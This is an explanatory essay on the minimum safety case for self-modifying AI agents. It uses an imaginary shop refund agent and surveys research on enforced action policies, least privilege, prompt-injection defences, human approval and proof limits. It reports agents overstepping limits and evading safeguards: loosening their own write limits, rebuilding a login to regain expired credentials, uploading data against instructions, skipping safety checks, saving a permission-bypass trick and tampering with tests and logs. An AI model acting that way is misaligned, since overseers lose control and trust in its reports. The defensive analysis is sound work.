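# The minimum safety case for a self-modifying AI agent in production

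## What a minimum safety case is, and what changes when an agent can modify itself

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and AI developers have recently begun to write them too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment system, to act over many steps. Some agents now also change themselves by storing lessons, rewriting their own instructions or editing the code that runs them, and their later work runs on the changed version. A company that wants to put such an agent into production has to decide how much evidence is enough, and no standard sets the minimum.

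An imaginary online shop has a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, and may refund up to 50 euros a case and 2,000 euros a day without asking anyone. Each night it goes through the day's conversations and rewrites its own instructions, its skill files (written procedures for recurring jobs, such as handling a parcel that never arrived) and its tool wrappers (small programs that turn the model's output into a call to, say, the payment service). Working systems already do all three kinds of rewriting. If the refund limits hold, the agent can wrongly pay out at most 2,000 euros a day, and its safety case has to justify the assumption that they will. The safety case also has to address harms that spending limits don't prevent, such as turning away customers who are owed money or leaking someone's address.

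### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and builds on a structure safety engineers already used, made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

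For the shop, one claim might be that the agent cannot pay out more than 2,000 euros in a day. The evidence might be a test log showing that the payment service refused the forty-first refund of 50 euros. The safety case then needs an argument that the limit will also hold on every other day. That argument might depend on smaller claims that the payment service, not the agent, keeps the running total, that there is no other route to the money, and that the agent's credentials cannot reset the count. Each of these needs its own evidence. People skimp on this part, and when they do, critics can fairly call the safety case paperwork.

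A case also has a scope, which is the users, tools, data and budgets for which the claim is supposed to hold. Evidence about refunds to the shop's own customers does not support letting the same agent issue vouchers or lending it to a second shop with a different payment service.

Some claims are comparative. The shop might show only that the agent makes no more wrong refunds than its staff did. Lee and colleagues point out that developers judge many AI systems this way, against people or older software that nobody formally certified. This argument is weaker because it allows the agent whatever error rate the staff had, and often no one measured that rate.

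### What an agent can change about itself

The harness is the software around the model that manages its context, tools, permissions and stopping rules. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the editable harness into four components: what the model sees and remembers, how a run proceeds and when it stops, how the model's output becomes an action, and what checks happen before the agent finishes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven functions, one of which covers sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), permissions, approvals and logs. Under that wider definition, a company that lets an agent "edit its harness" may have let it edit its own safeguards.

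An agent counts as self-modifying when its own runs, or an optimiser attached to it, make lasting changes to its prompts, memory, skills, harness or weights. Wei and colleagues give a test for changes to the harness. The system must use feedback from its own runs to build or choose revisions, it must remain able to do so again, and later runs must load the revisions it accepted. Learning a reusable procedure passes this test, but adding lines to a log or summarising a long conversation under fixed rules does not. An agent still counts as self-modifying if a person approves every change.

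An agent's mutable surface is the set of parts that the agent or its optimiser may change. In current research systems, it ranges from working memory to prompts, skill files and tools. Vestrum, described by Shah and Kathrotia, looks for the earliest step at which an agent's memory drifted during a long scientific task, and updates what the agent keeps in working memory. GEPA rewrites prompts after reflecting on records of earlier runs. SkillOpt edits skill files, and Wei and colleagues report that it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet work, from 37% to 76%. They also describe a plugin for the coding agent Codex that lets the agent write new tools in the middle of a job and keep them. On a simulated office task, it wrote tools for batch lookup and for summaries, and its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, though that first task took more time and more tokens than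 before.

Harness code can change too. Shah and Kathrotia started from a 142-line harness, held the model fixed, and let an optimiser edit one module at a time, with a check before each edit took effect. The agent went from fixing 2 of 40 unseen software bugs to fixing 16. The deepest layer an agent can change is its model's weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that retrain their own model on data they generated. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, trains on its own attempts.

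The shop's agent changes its own prompts, skills and tools, but only the model's supplier changes the weights. Gains of the size just described are the reason a shop would want an agent that can modify itself.

### Why a case for a fixed system stops working

In aviation or rail, once engineers have validated a system against its requirements, the safety argument mostly holds until the next design change. The refund agent rewrites its own instructions every night. If the shop tests it thoroughly on a Monday and finds nothing wrong, customers will be talking to an agent with different instructions on Tuesday morning. A month later, the agent in production may be thirty rewrites away from the version the shop tested. Lee and colleagues conclude that such changes "invalidate static evidence".

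A more capable version of an agent can't be assumed to be as safe as the one before it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) found reports of declining safety along every route of self-modification it examined: model, memory, tools and workflow. SEAgent's rate of completing unsafe tasks on the RiOSWorld benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In other experiments, agents that had gathered experience only on harmless tasks became easier to attack on risky ones later. These are research systems, mostly tested on text and code, and a product with a strict release check might do better.

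*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same trick for getting around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other finishes its task, earns a high score, and saves the trick as a reusable skill, which later jobs then call without anyone seeing where it came from. The original failure was the same in both agents, but in the second, a scoring process selected it and a file preserved it.

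Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, put this into a small model. They write the agent at time t as A(t) = (Θ, M, T, W), for weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. Each round goes through these steps:

1. The agent works on a task and leaves a record of the run.
2. Feedback on that record produces a set of candidate updates.
3. A selection rule picks one of them, or none.
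4. The system commits the choice, which gives A(t+1).

Every candidate has an estimate of how useful it is and a separate condition for whether the system has the evidence and authority to commit it. The paper warns that "utility does not authorize promotion". At the shop, a skill that says "refund at once if the customer threatens a bad review" would probably raise satisfaction scores, but the scores alone would not show that the shop was rewarding customers for making threats.

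Checking each change separately doesn't fully solve this either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats long chains of locally sensible updates as a separate risk, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives an example in which a user gets access he should not have when two updated parts of a harness are in force together. The shop could have the same problem if one rewrite accepted a long-standing customer's word as proof and another marked anyone with an old email thread as long-standing. Each rewrite might pass review on its own, but with both in force, the agent could give money to a stranger because of an old email thread.

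The agent could also remove its own safeguards. If a programmer put the check for the 50-euro limit inside the refund tool's wrapper, which would be a natural place for it, the check is in one of the files the agent rewrites at night. The agent could delete it without any ill intent while making the wrapper shorter and faster. It could also alter the script that grades it and the log that records what it did, if it can write to those files. Self-improving agents have tampered with tests and logs they could write to.

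Security practice assumes that people direct the analysis and that the object they analyze takes no part in it, as Dykstra (2026) describes in *Accountable partial understanding*. This assumption fails when an agent rewrites its own instructions and then writes the summary its reviewer reads, because the agent is then taking part in the analysis.

The shop can repair the case in two ways, and it probably needs both. The first is to keep the case up to date. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes methods that work out which parts of a case an update affects and produce new evidence for those parts first. These methods work well where the effects of a change are easy to trace, but less well for a rewritten paragraph of instructions, which might affect nearly anything the agent does.

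The shop can also claim that any version of the agent that passes certain checks and runs under certain limits is acceptably safe, rather than claiming that one particular version is safe. Evidence about the payment service then remains valid after the nightly rewrite, because the daily limit holds whatever the agent's instructions say, but the shop must gather new evidence about the agent's judgement for each version. The argument now depends on the checks and limits, and it fails if the agent can alter them.

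### Two proposals for the minimum

Tangle, a company that sells tooling for agents, published a list of ten layers in June 2026 as the least a production self-improving agent needs. It is one company's list, and the same post explains how Tangle's own software packages supply many of the items. Still, it is concrete enough to argue with. The ten layers, with the evidence Tangle wants for each, are:

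1. Ownership: someone accountable for the agent, and someone who approves releases.
2. Scope: the users, domain, tools, data and client organisations covered, and the authority caps, meaning upper limits set outside the agent on what it may do, spend or reach.
3. Action policy: enforced rules on which actions the agent may take, which it may not, which need approval, and how much it may spend.
4. Isolation: boundaries around the places where its code and tools run.
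5. Data boundary: removal of sensitive details, records of where information came from, rules on how long to keep it, and separation between clients.
6. Eval boundary: test tasks hidden from the agent, planted markers that reveal a leak, a judge the agent cannot influence, and a check that the test ran on the real system and not a stand-in.
7. Red team: deliberate attacks, including prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads), data theft and attempts to gain permissions.
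8. Promotion: a side-by-side gain over the current version on hidden tasks, a cost ceiling, a passed red-team test and a way back to the old version.
9. Monitoring: records of runs, outcomes, incidents and overspending.
10. Governance report: a machine-readable file that maps the evidence onto whichever governance framework the company has chosen.

Under Tangle's rule for shipping, a candidate (the proposed new version) may replace the incumbent (the one now running) if and only if it improves on the incumbent, the evidence is complete, the controls pass, and the owner accepts the residual risk (the risk that remains after all the controls). Because all four conditions are required, nothing can make up for a failed control. If a company combined everything into one score instead, a large gain in customer satisfaction could make up for a failed security test.

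However, Tangle gives no figure for how large a gain must be, how many attacks a red team should try or how much risk is too much, so two companies could both satisfy the list with very different amounts of evidence. Taken literally, the requirement that every candidate "improves" might also block a rewrite that made the refund agent harder to trick but slightly slower with ordinary complaints. A company that adopts the rule would want to count safety gains as improvements or have a separate route for security fixes.

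Shah and Kathrotia's shorter list, from November 2026, comes from engineering research and sets four safety boundaries for harnesses that edit themselves. Grading scripts, test suites and logs stay in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. A modified harness can never grant itself broader access to files, networks or processes than its parent had. Saved memories, learned rules and generated plugins count as untrusted input, each with a record of where it came from and a limit on the tokens it may consume. The evolved code gets ordinary automated software tests, including tests of its error handling.

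Much of this overlaps with Tangle's eval boundary, action policy, isolation and data boundary. Shah and Kathrotia's boundaries don't cover who owns the risk or what the agent is for, which a company needs to settle but a paper on harness design can leave out. They do include testing the new code as code and retesting archived versions whenever the safety rules get stricter. Neither is in Tangle's minimum list of ten layers, though Tangle mentions the first elsewhere in its post. Without the retesting, a rollback (a return to an earlier version after a failure) could leave the shop running an agent that fails the current rules.

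Dykstra's six conditions for accountable use of systems that nobody fully understands suggest another omission from both minimum lists, an expiry date for the evidence. The conditions include visible residual unknowns and upkeep over time, and Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", a probe of how accountability holds up when circumstances change. An expiry date seems to me too important to leave implicit for an agent that changes nightly. A passed test should lapse when the version that passed it is replaced.

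Although the two lists differ, they share the principle that whatever is being optimised must not control its own permissions, grader or logs. In Tangle's wording, "the optimizer cannot own the gate that decides its promotion". Shah and Kathrotia state the principle as a rule for the whole architecture. Wei and colleagues build it into their definitions, so that a candidate may revise its own internal checks but never the final assessment. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies it to permissions, using a runtime where the actions an agent sees may change but its authority over real resources stays fixed.

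Agreement among designers is weaker evidence than a field trial, but the principle rests mainly on logic, since a higher score doesn't show improvement if the agent could edit the scoring. The principle is necessary but far from sufficient. *Agent libOS* acknowledges that its boundary does not prove an agent will reason safely. A refund agent with perfectly protected limits can still give 2,000 euros a day to the wrong people. According to the *Cross-Scenario Survey*, nobody yet knows whether a self-modifying loop can stay safe over many rounds without human input. That is a good reason to take Tangle's ownership layer seriously, even though it is the least technical item on the list.

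### What AI laboratories mean by a safety case

The large AI developers use "safety case" for a different kind of document, one about a model's capabilities and the severe harms they could cause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on such risks. The policies covered in its original 2024 edition all used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections.

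Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, Google uses a safety case to help assess the remaining risk. Google DeepMind has also published a safety case arguing that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue its own goals.

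Other laboratories use the term more sparingly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is still working on the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, outlines protections at each stage from research to public release, including sandboxes and monitoring, which look much more like Tangle's layers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for "Risk Reports" with external review. In the first, Anthropic assessed how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risks. Anthropic's risk assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model is closer to the concerns of an agent's owner, because it considers whether a model with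 powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions.

None of this can replace the shop's own safety case. Google reassesses a later version of a model when it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier justification. A rewritten skill file about lost parcels would not trigger that reassessment, yet it could cost the shop its full daily limit. The shop's case can't replace the developer's either, because a flawless record on refunds is not evidence about bioweapons risk.

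The supplier's documents are one useful input for the shop, but they describe the model as the supplier tested it. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model without giving the customer control or even notice. The shop would do well to fix the model version in its contract, or to treat every supplier update as a new candidate that must pass the same checks as the agent's own rewrites.

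The shop must produce the rest of the evidence itself. The table lists Tangle's ten layers in order, with the kind of evidence each one yields, an example from the refund agent, and the event that makes the evidence out of date.

| Layer | Kind of evidence | Example for the refund agent | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Signed decision by a named person | The head of customer service accepts a possible loss of 2,000 euros a day | A new owner, or a larger risk |
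| Scope | Written limits, compared with the live settings | A list of permitted tools and customers, with both refund caps | Any new tool, data source or cap |
| Action policy | Tests and logs of enforced rules; sometimes a proof | The payment service refuses a refund of 50.01 euros | A change to the rules or the payment service |
| Isolation | Results of attempts to get out | The overnight job fails to open the payment credentials | A change to the sandbox or the machine under it |
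| Data boundary | Records of origin, and scans of stored text | Each learned rule links to its source conversations; skill files hold no card numbers | Every rewrite |
| Eval boundary | Access records and leak checks | The optimiser never opened the hidden test complaints | Every rewrite |
| Red team | Attack success rates | Testers send complaints with hidden orders to pay | Every rewrite, and every new kind of attack |
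| Promotion | Paired comparison of two versions | Old and new agents answer the same hidden complaints | Every rewrite |
| Monitoring | Records from real use | Refunds, reversals and repeat complaints after release | Continuously |
| Governance report | Links from evidence to a framework's requirements | A file that ties each test result to a requirement | New evidence, or a revised framework |

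## Enforced rules: what the agent may do without asking

The shop's two refund limits are part of its action policy. Code can enforce such a policy because an agent affects the outside world only through its tools. A programmer can write exact rules for tool calls because each has a fixed form, with the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. No program can reliably check the free text in which a model reasons.

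### From a proposed action to a decision

At the shop, a decision might go like this:

1. The agent proposes a typed action, such as a refund of 30 euros for order 1182 to the card that paid for it.
2. A checker outside the model looks for that type of action on a list of allowed types.
3. The checker compares the arguments with the rules for that type, and the cost with the limit per case and with what remains of the day's budget.
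4. The action runs, or the checker refuses it and returns an error to the agent, or the request waits for a person.

Tangle writes its own rule as a formula with seven conditions. One of them demands approval for every action with an effect outside the system, and taken literally that would send every refund to a person, however small. The shop wants small refunds to go through alone, so it could treat the 50-euro limit as approval given in advance:

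run(a) if and only if type(a) ∈ T and args(a) ∈ V and cost(a) ≤ B and (cost(a) ≤ m or approved(a))

Here, a is the proposed action, T the set of allowed types, V the set of valid arguments, B what remains of the day's 2,000 euros, and m the 50-euro limit per case. The checker sends an action that fails only the last condition to a person and refuses an action that fails any of the others.

Suppose 1,400 euros remain and three customers write in. The first received a cracked mug and wants 30 euros refunded to the card used to buy it. Every condition holds, so the refund runs and B falls to 1,370. The second also wants 30 euros, but asks for it to be sent to a bank account named in the email. The amount is fine, but V contains only the original payment method, so the checker refuses the request. The third wants 80 euros back for a torn coat. That request fails only the 50-euro condition, so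 it waits for a member of staff.

Tangle also calls for each action to come with an expected outcome and "kill criteria", the conditions for calling it off. These may help a reviewer, but a simple checker can confirm only that the agent filled them in.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. Its example rule runs before any money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user if not. A rule can also stop the action, run a different one, or make the model re-examine its own plan. The last option is much weaker evidence for a safety case because it returns the decision to a model.

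### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

The shop could write "never refund more than 50 euros" into the agent's instructions. This is easy and it helps, but the agent may still break the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that lacked some of the facts they needed to apply company rules. Putting the rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, so the agents still broke the rules in about four in ten.

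Developers often have no built-in control that could replace a written instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md and also offers built-in controls that block an action before it happens. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing words such as "never" and "must". A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and tried to match each one to a built-in control, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Only 4.4% of the security rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Under looser standards for a match, the figures were about 14% and 17%.

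The rule "do not run rails credentials" had a match, because a control can block that exact command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" had none, because the controls match commands and file paths and can't read file contents. Both rules are ordinary sentences in the same kind of file, and nothing shows the developer which one is enforced. The method missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and teams may protect some of the unmatched rules with their own scripts, so 4.4% is not the share of rules that hold in practice.

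Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested a case closer to the shop's, in which the agent can edit the file that contains its limits. A user had asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write, and the agent added the folder to its own list of writable places and carried on. To see how common this was, the researchers gave GPT-5.6-luna ordinary requests and a tool for changing its own settings, six of which were limits. With no defence, the model loosened a limit on 25 of 72 requests.

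A prompt that prohibited changes to the six settings by name stopped all 36 requests that used those names; without it, 17 of 36 got through. It did not help with requests that only described a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, where 10 of 36 got through, compared with 8 without the prompt. A prompt that described the forbidden effects helped with the requests that described a goal but not with those that named the settings. With both prompts, 4 of 36 requests still got through. A check in the code that saves the settings let no forbidden changes through in 167 cases across two models, although the models tried to make them in 65 of those cases.

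The shop's test log should include refusals, not just an absence of bad refunds. In another test on the same software, a safeguard against hostile web pages allowed 0 harmful actions in 6, but the model had never tried a forbidden action, so there was nothing for the safeguard to block. Hossain and Mahmud's check also guards only one tool. An agent with a command line could rewrite the settings file directly, which is another reason for the shop to keep its limits in the payment service.

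Some rules have to stay in the prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls prompt rules "Pretty Please" requests and recommends hard enforcement wherever someone can define the rule precisely, but it says no exact check exists for something like flattery. The shop can ask its agent to be polite in the prompt, but it should enforce rules about money in code.

### Least privilege and single-use credentials

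Least privilege is an old principle of computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. Researchers often test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the text the agent reads. Even a crude version helps there, such as a filter in which a language model reads the user's request before the agent starts and removes the tools that seem irrelevant. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated this filter's results and found that attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, while the agent finished 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, about as many as with no defence. With another defence, which marks outside text so that the model will distrust it, attacks succeeded 40.2% of the time.

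*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the principle to tools' arguments as well as the tools themselves. A language model writes a policy for each task, such as one that allows messages only to Alice, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each update narrows or widens what the agent may do. Updates that narrow it take effect at once, and those that widen it need approval. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates widened the agent's permissions.

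The shop's agent also rewrites the wrappers around its own tools. A new version of "look up order" could keep its name while also sending the order somewhere else, and a checker that reads only names and arguments would let it pass. Microsoft found a similar gap in its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems. An outside tool server could expand what its tools did after the company had connected it, and nothing in the protocol would detect the change. The system therefore also needs a check where the effect happens, such as in the payment service. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) puts one lower, in the operating system's core, which blocks any function the agent hasn't been granted.

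Credentials need the same treatment. In an early test of Microsoft's agent, its short-lived GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete it, and saved the new tokens for later. Microsoft has since stopped giving it real credentials. A tool now receives a meaningless handle, which a proxy outside the agent's environment exchanges for a real credential only for one tool call, one destination and one operation. The handle then stops working. In the shop, a handle would work only for a single refund of 30 euros on order 1182.

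### Treating a complaint as data

Tangle's rule is that "tool output is untrusted input". Almost everything the refund agent reads comes from strangers, and one of them may send an email saying that the shop's manager has approved a double refund. The agent needs the facts in that email but should not follow instructions in it.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, builds this separation into the agent. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools or give the first model instructions. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A hostile email could still change the order number the second model extracts, but it could not add a step to the program. The labels also let the interpreter block a payment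 whose destination came from an email.

Enforced rules work best when the user says exactly what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases on open tasks, where outside text determined the action itself, and in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything. "Deal with this complaint" is an open task. Progent and two other systems that restrict actions kept attack success rates at 11% or less even on open tasks, but Progent and one of the others often did so by permitting only read-only tools, which would prevent a refund agent from issuing refunds.

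### What enforcement costs in useful work

In published tests, enforcement stopped most attacks, but the amount of useful work lost varied a good deal. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two policies on one enforcement system, FORGE. The policy with slightly fewer successful attacks completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the other. That policy used the labels from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which mark how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of data is. *SPA* (2026) found a similar loss with data-flow rules. About half the runs stopped, typically because the agent tried to use untrusted text as an argument to a more trusted tool, as the refund agent does every time it copies an order number from an email. *aiAuthZ* (2026) restricted payments to known payees and lost a fifth of the useful work because it blocked one legitimate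 payment to someone new.

| Source | Defence and test | Attacks or hazards that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, on AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| Wang and colleagues | AgentSpec, on a household robot | Up to 79%, by type of hazard, to 0% | 58.6% to 54.3% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FORGE, tracking where data came from, on AgentDojo | 14.1% to 0.9% | 83.7% to 62.5% |
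| *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | FORGE, with confidentiality and trust labels, on AgentDojo | 14.1% to 0.6% | 83.7% to 33.2% |
| *SPA* | Data-flow rules, on AgentDojo | 0.4% to 0% | 53.0% to 29.0% |
| *aiAuthZ* | Known payees only, on 20 AgentDojo banking pairs | 0% to 0% | 100% to 80% |

The rows use different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison, testing ten defences on five models against an attacker that rewrites its text after each attempt. CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced useful work the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced useful work by up to 7 percentage points, though its designers had found almost no loss, and the rewritten attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting raised the attacker's success rate from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, a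 text filter. Restricting actions seems to hold up better than trying to recognise hostile text.

The benefit also shrinks as models improve. Both 2026 models in *aiAuthZ* resisted the attack without help, so on that test the payee list only reduced the useful work they completed. The models still attempted seven of the attacker's tool calls, which the list blocked. That is some reason for a shop with real money at stake to keep the list and add a quick way to approve new payees.

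Wang and colleagues had a language model write rules from examples, and these caught 87% of risky code. Some of the misses came from rules that protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones. Rules can also be too broad. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) records 64 refusals over seven weeks of research with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands together, and the software refused the whole chain because of one part.

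### Limits on data

To prevent leaks, the shop's data boundary limits where data may go, what the agent may see, and whose data it may mix.

Microsoft's agent once needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet and uploaded the image. The image was a test, but it could have contained customer data. The agent's prompt prohibited the upload, but it went through because the network didn't block it. Microsoft now blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. The shop could do the same, approving its payment service, order database and mail server.

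Data has to be redacted before the model reads it. Microsoft's agent found a credential in a customer's code, repeated it in its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. By then the credential had already been copied. Microsoft is now piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. The shop's nightly rewrite carries the same risk because it reads everyone's conversations and could easily put a real address into a skill file as an example. The shop should strip personal details before that job starts.

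Customers also need to be kept separate from one another. During the day, the agent's credential for a case should give access only to the orders of the customer who wrote in. Microsoft goes further and uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory and credentials are available in a session before the model starts reasoning. The aim is to stop ordinary users from teaching a shared agent habits that later affect someone with more authority. All the shop's customers are ordinary users in this sense, and the nightly rewrite learns from all of them.

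A data rule still covers only what its author thought of. *NOMOS* (2026) describes software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In one of its travel tests, an attack got the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid this.

### When people approve too easily

Sending doubtful actions to a person is a safeguard only if the person reviews them and can tell what they would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval of every action because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do.

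However, fatigue may not be the whole problem. In a second study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 60% of the excessive ones. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them and blocked 54%. The third wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide on most actions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive ones they saw.

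The people who saw the most prompts did best, which we wouldn't expect if the prompts had tired them. But sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short to show habits that form over months, and some of the third group joined later without random assignment. Even the best group let through four in ten, though they were presumably not yet tired. A lounge pass looks reasonable to someone who isn't thinking about what the user asked for.

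One option is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its approval prompts by 84%. Another is to tier approval by risk, so that people see only the actions that could do serious damage. The same paper, from May, found no product that did this, but Microsoft is now building a version. Its agent can currently read freely, needs approval for every change, and can't delete anything. The new version adds a guard, separate from the agent's reasoning, that scores each action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current.

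Giving approvers better information should help too. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses another language model as the approver and gives it a report of a command's effects, including anything the command sets up to happen later. Tangle recommends showing a human approver the expected outcome, who is affected and how to undo the action. For the 80-euro coat, an employee might see the order, the customer's photo and any earlier refunds, but no summary written by the agent. For refunds above some higher amount, two employees might have to agree.

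Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). That may be sensible for someone watching the screen, but it doesn't help with a job that runs unattended at night.

### Harm from permitted actions

A checker that looks at one action at a time can miss a harmful sequence. The refund agent could get around the 50-euro limit by refunding the torn coat in two payments of 40 euros, each of which would pass. Checking a running total for each order prevents this, but there will be other harmful sequences that the rules miss. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into 609 test runs. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy had no rule against a particular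 combination of actions.

Agents also look for ways around a refusal, often without harmful intent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. Microsoft found that its agent could take a blocked action through another channel that skipped the check.

*CaMeLoT* offers a partial solution. Before a plan runs, it checks the whole plan against rules about the order of events, such as "no refund before the order lookup". A cap on the total protects the shop more where it applies, because it keeps refunds from exceeding 2,000 euros even in sequences nobody foresaw. Caps work for refunds because amounts of money can be added up, but no daily limit on leaked addresses would be sensible.

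Even a single permitted action can be wrong. Microsoft told its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent recalled a similar case that had turned out fine and shut the machine down anyway, which its permissions allowed. In the banking tests in *NOMOS*, attacks succeeded about 45% of the time without a defence. With the checks in place, none of the malicious calls that the benchmark counted got through, but attackers still diverted payments to people the user had paid before, because the rules allowed those payments.

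When the payment service refuses an unapproved refund of 50.01 euros, or a forty-first refund of 50 euros, the shop has good evidence that such payments can't get past that checkpoint, but no evidence that the first forty refunds went to customers who were owed money.

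## Mathematical proofs: limits that hold when the agent changes itself

Unlike tests, which can cover only existing versions of the agent, a mathematical proof can also cover versions that nobody has written yet, provided its assumptions still hold. But some things the shop would like to prove can't be proved in general by any method.

### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, shows that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. One such property is "never pays out more than 50 euros at once". The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, which are much easier to check. For example, a checker can always decide whether a file has more than 100 lines.

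Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that can be adapted to the shop. Suppose the agent rewrites its refund tool so that it first searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and pays out 1,000 euros if it finds one. The tool is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Trial runs of up to a million steps found nothing wrong with Pérez-Acle's version. Monitoring will eventually reveal any misbehaviour that occurs, but it can never prove that the program will always behave safely.

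Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. If a way of rewriting programs can destroy a safety property, no general procedure can decide which programs will keep that property after the next rewrite. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. This seems too strong, because the theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, and a company can reject most programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones.

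Some working software already does this. Pérez-Acle cites the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. The alternatives are to limit how long a program may run or block the forbidden action when the program attempts it, as the payment service does.

The obstacle may also be rare in ordinary code. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every one known to be unsafe. But programs written to defeat a particular checker got past every checker that didn't run them for the full time allowed. The shop's nightly rewrites are neither random nor hostile, but an optimiser that scores higher when the checker misses something could start to produce code that evades the checker, as a hostile programmer would.

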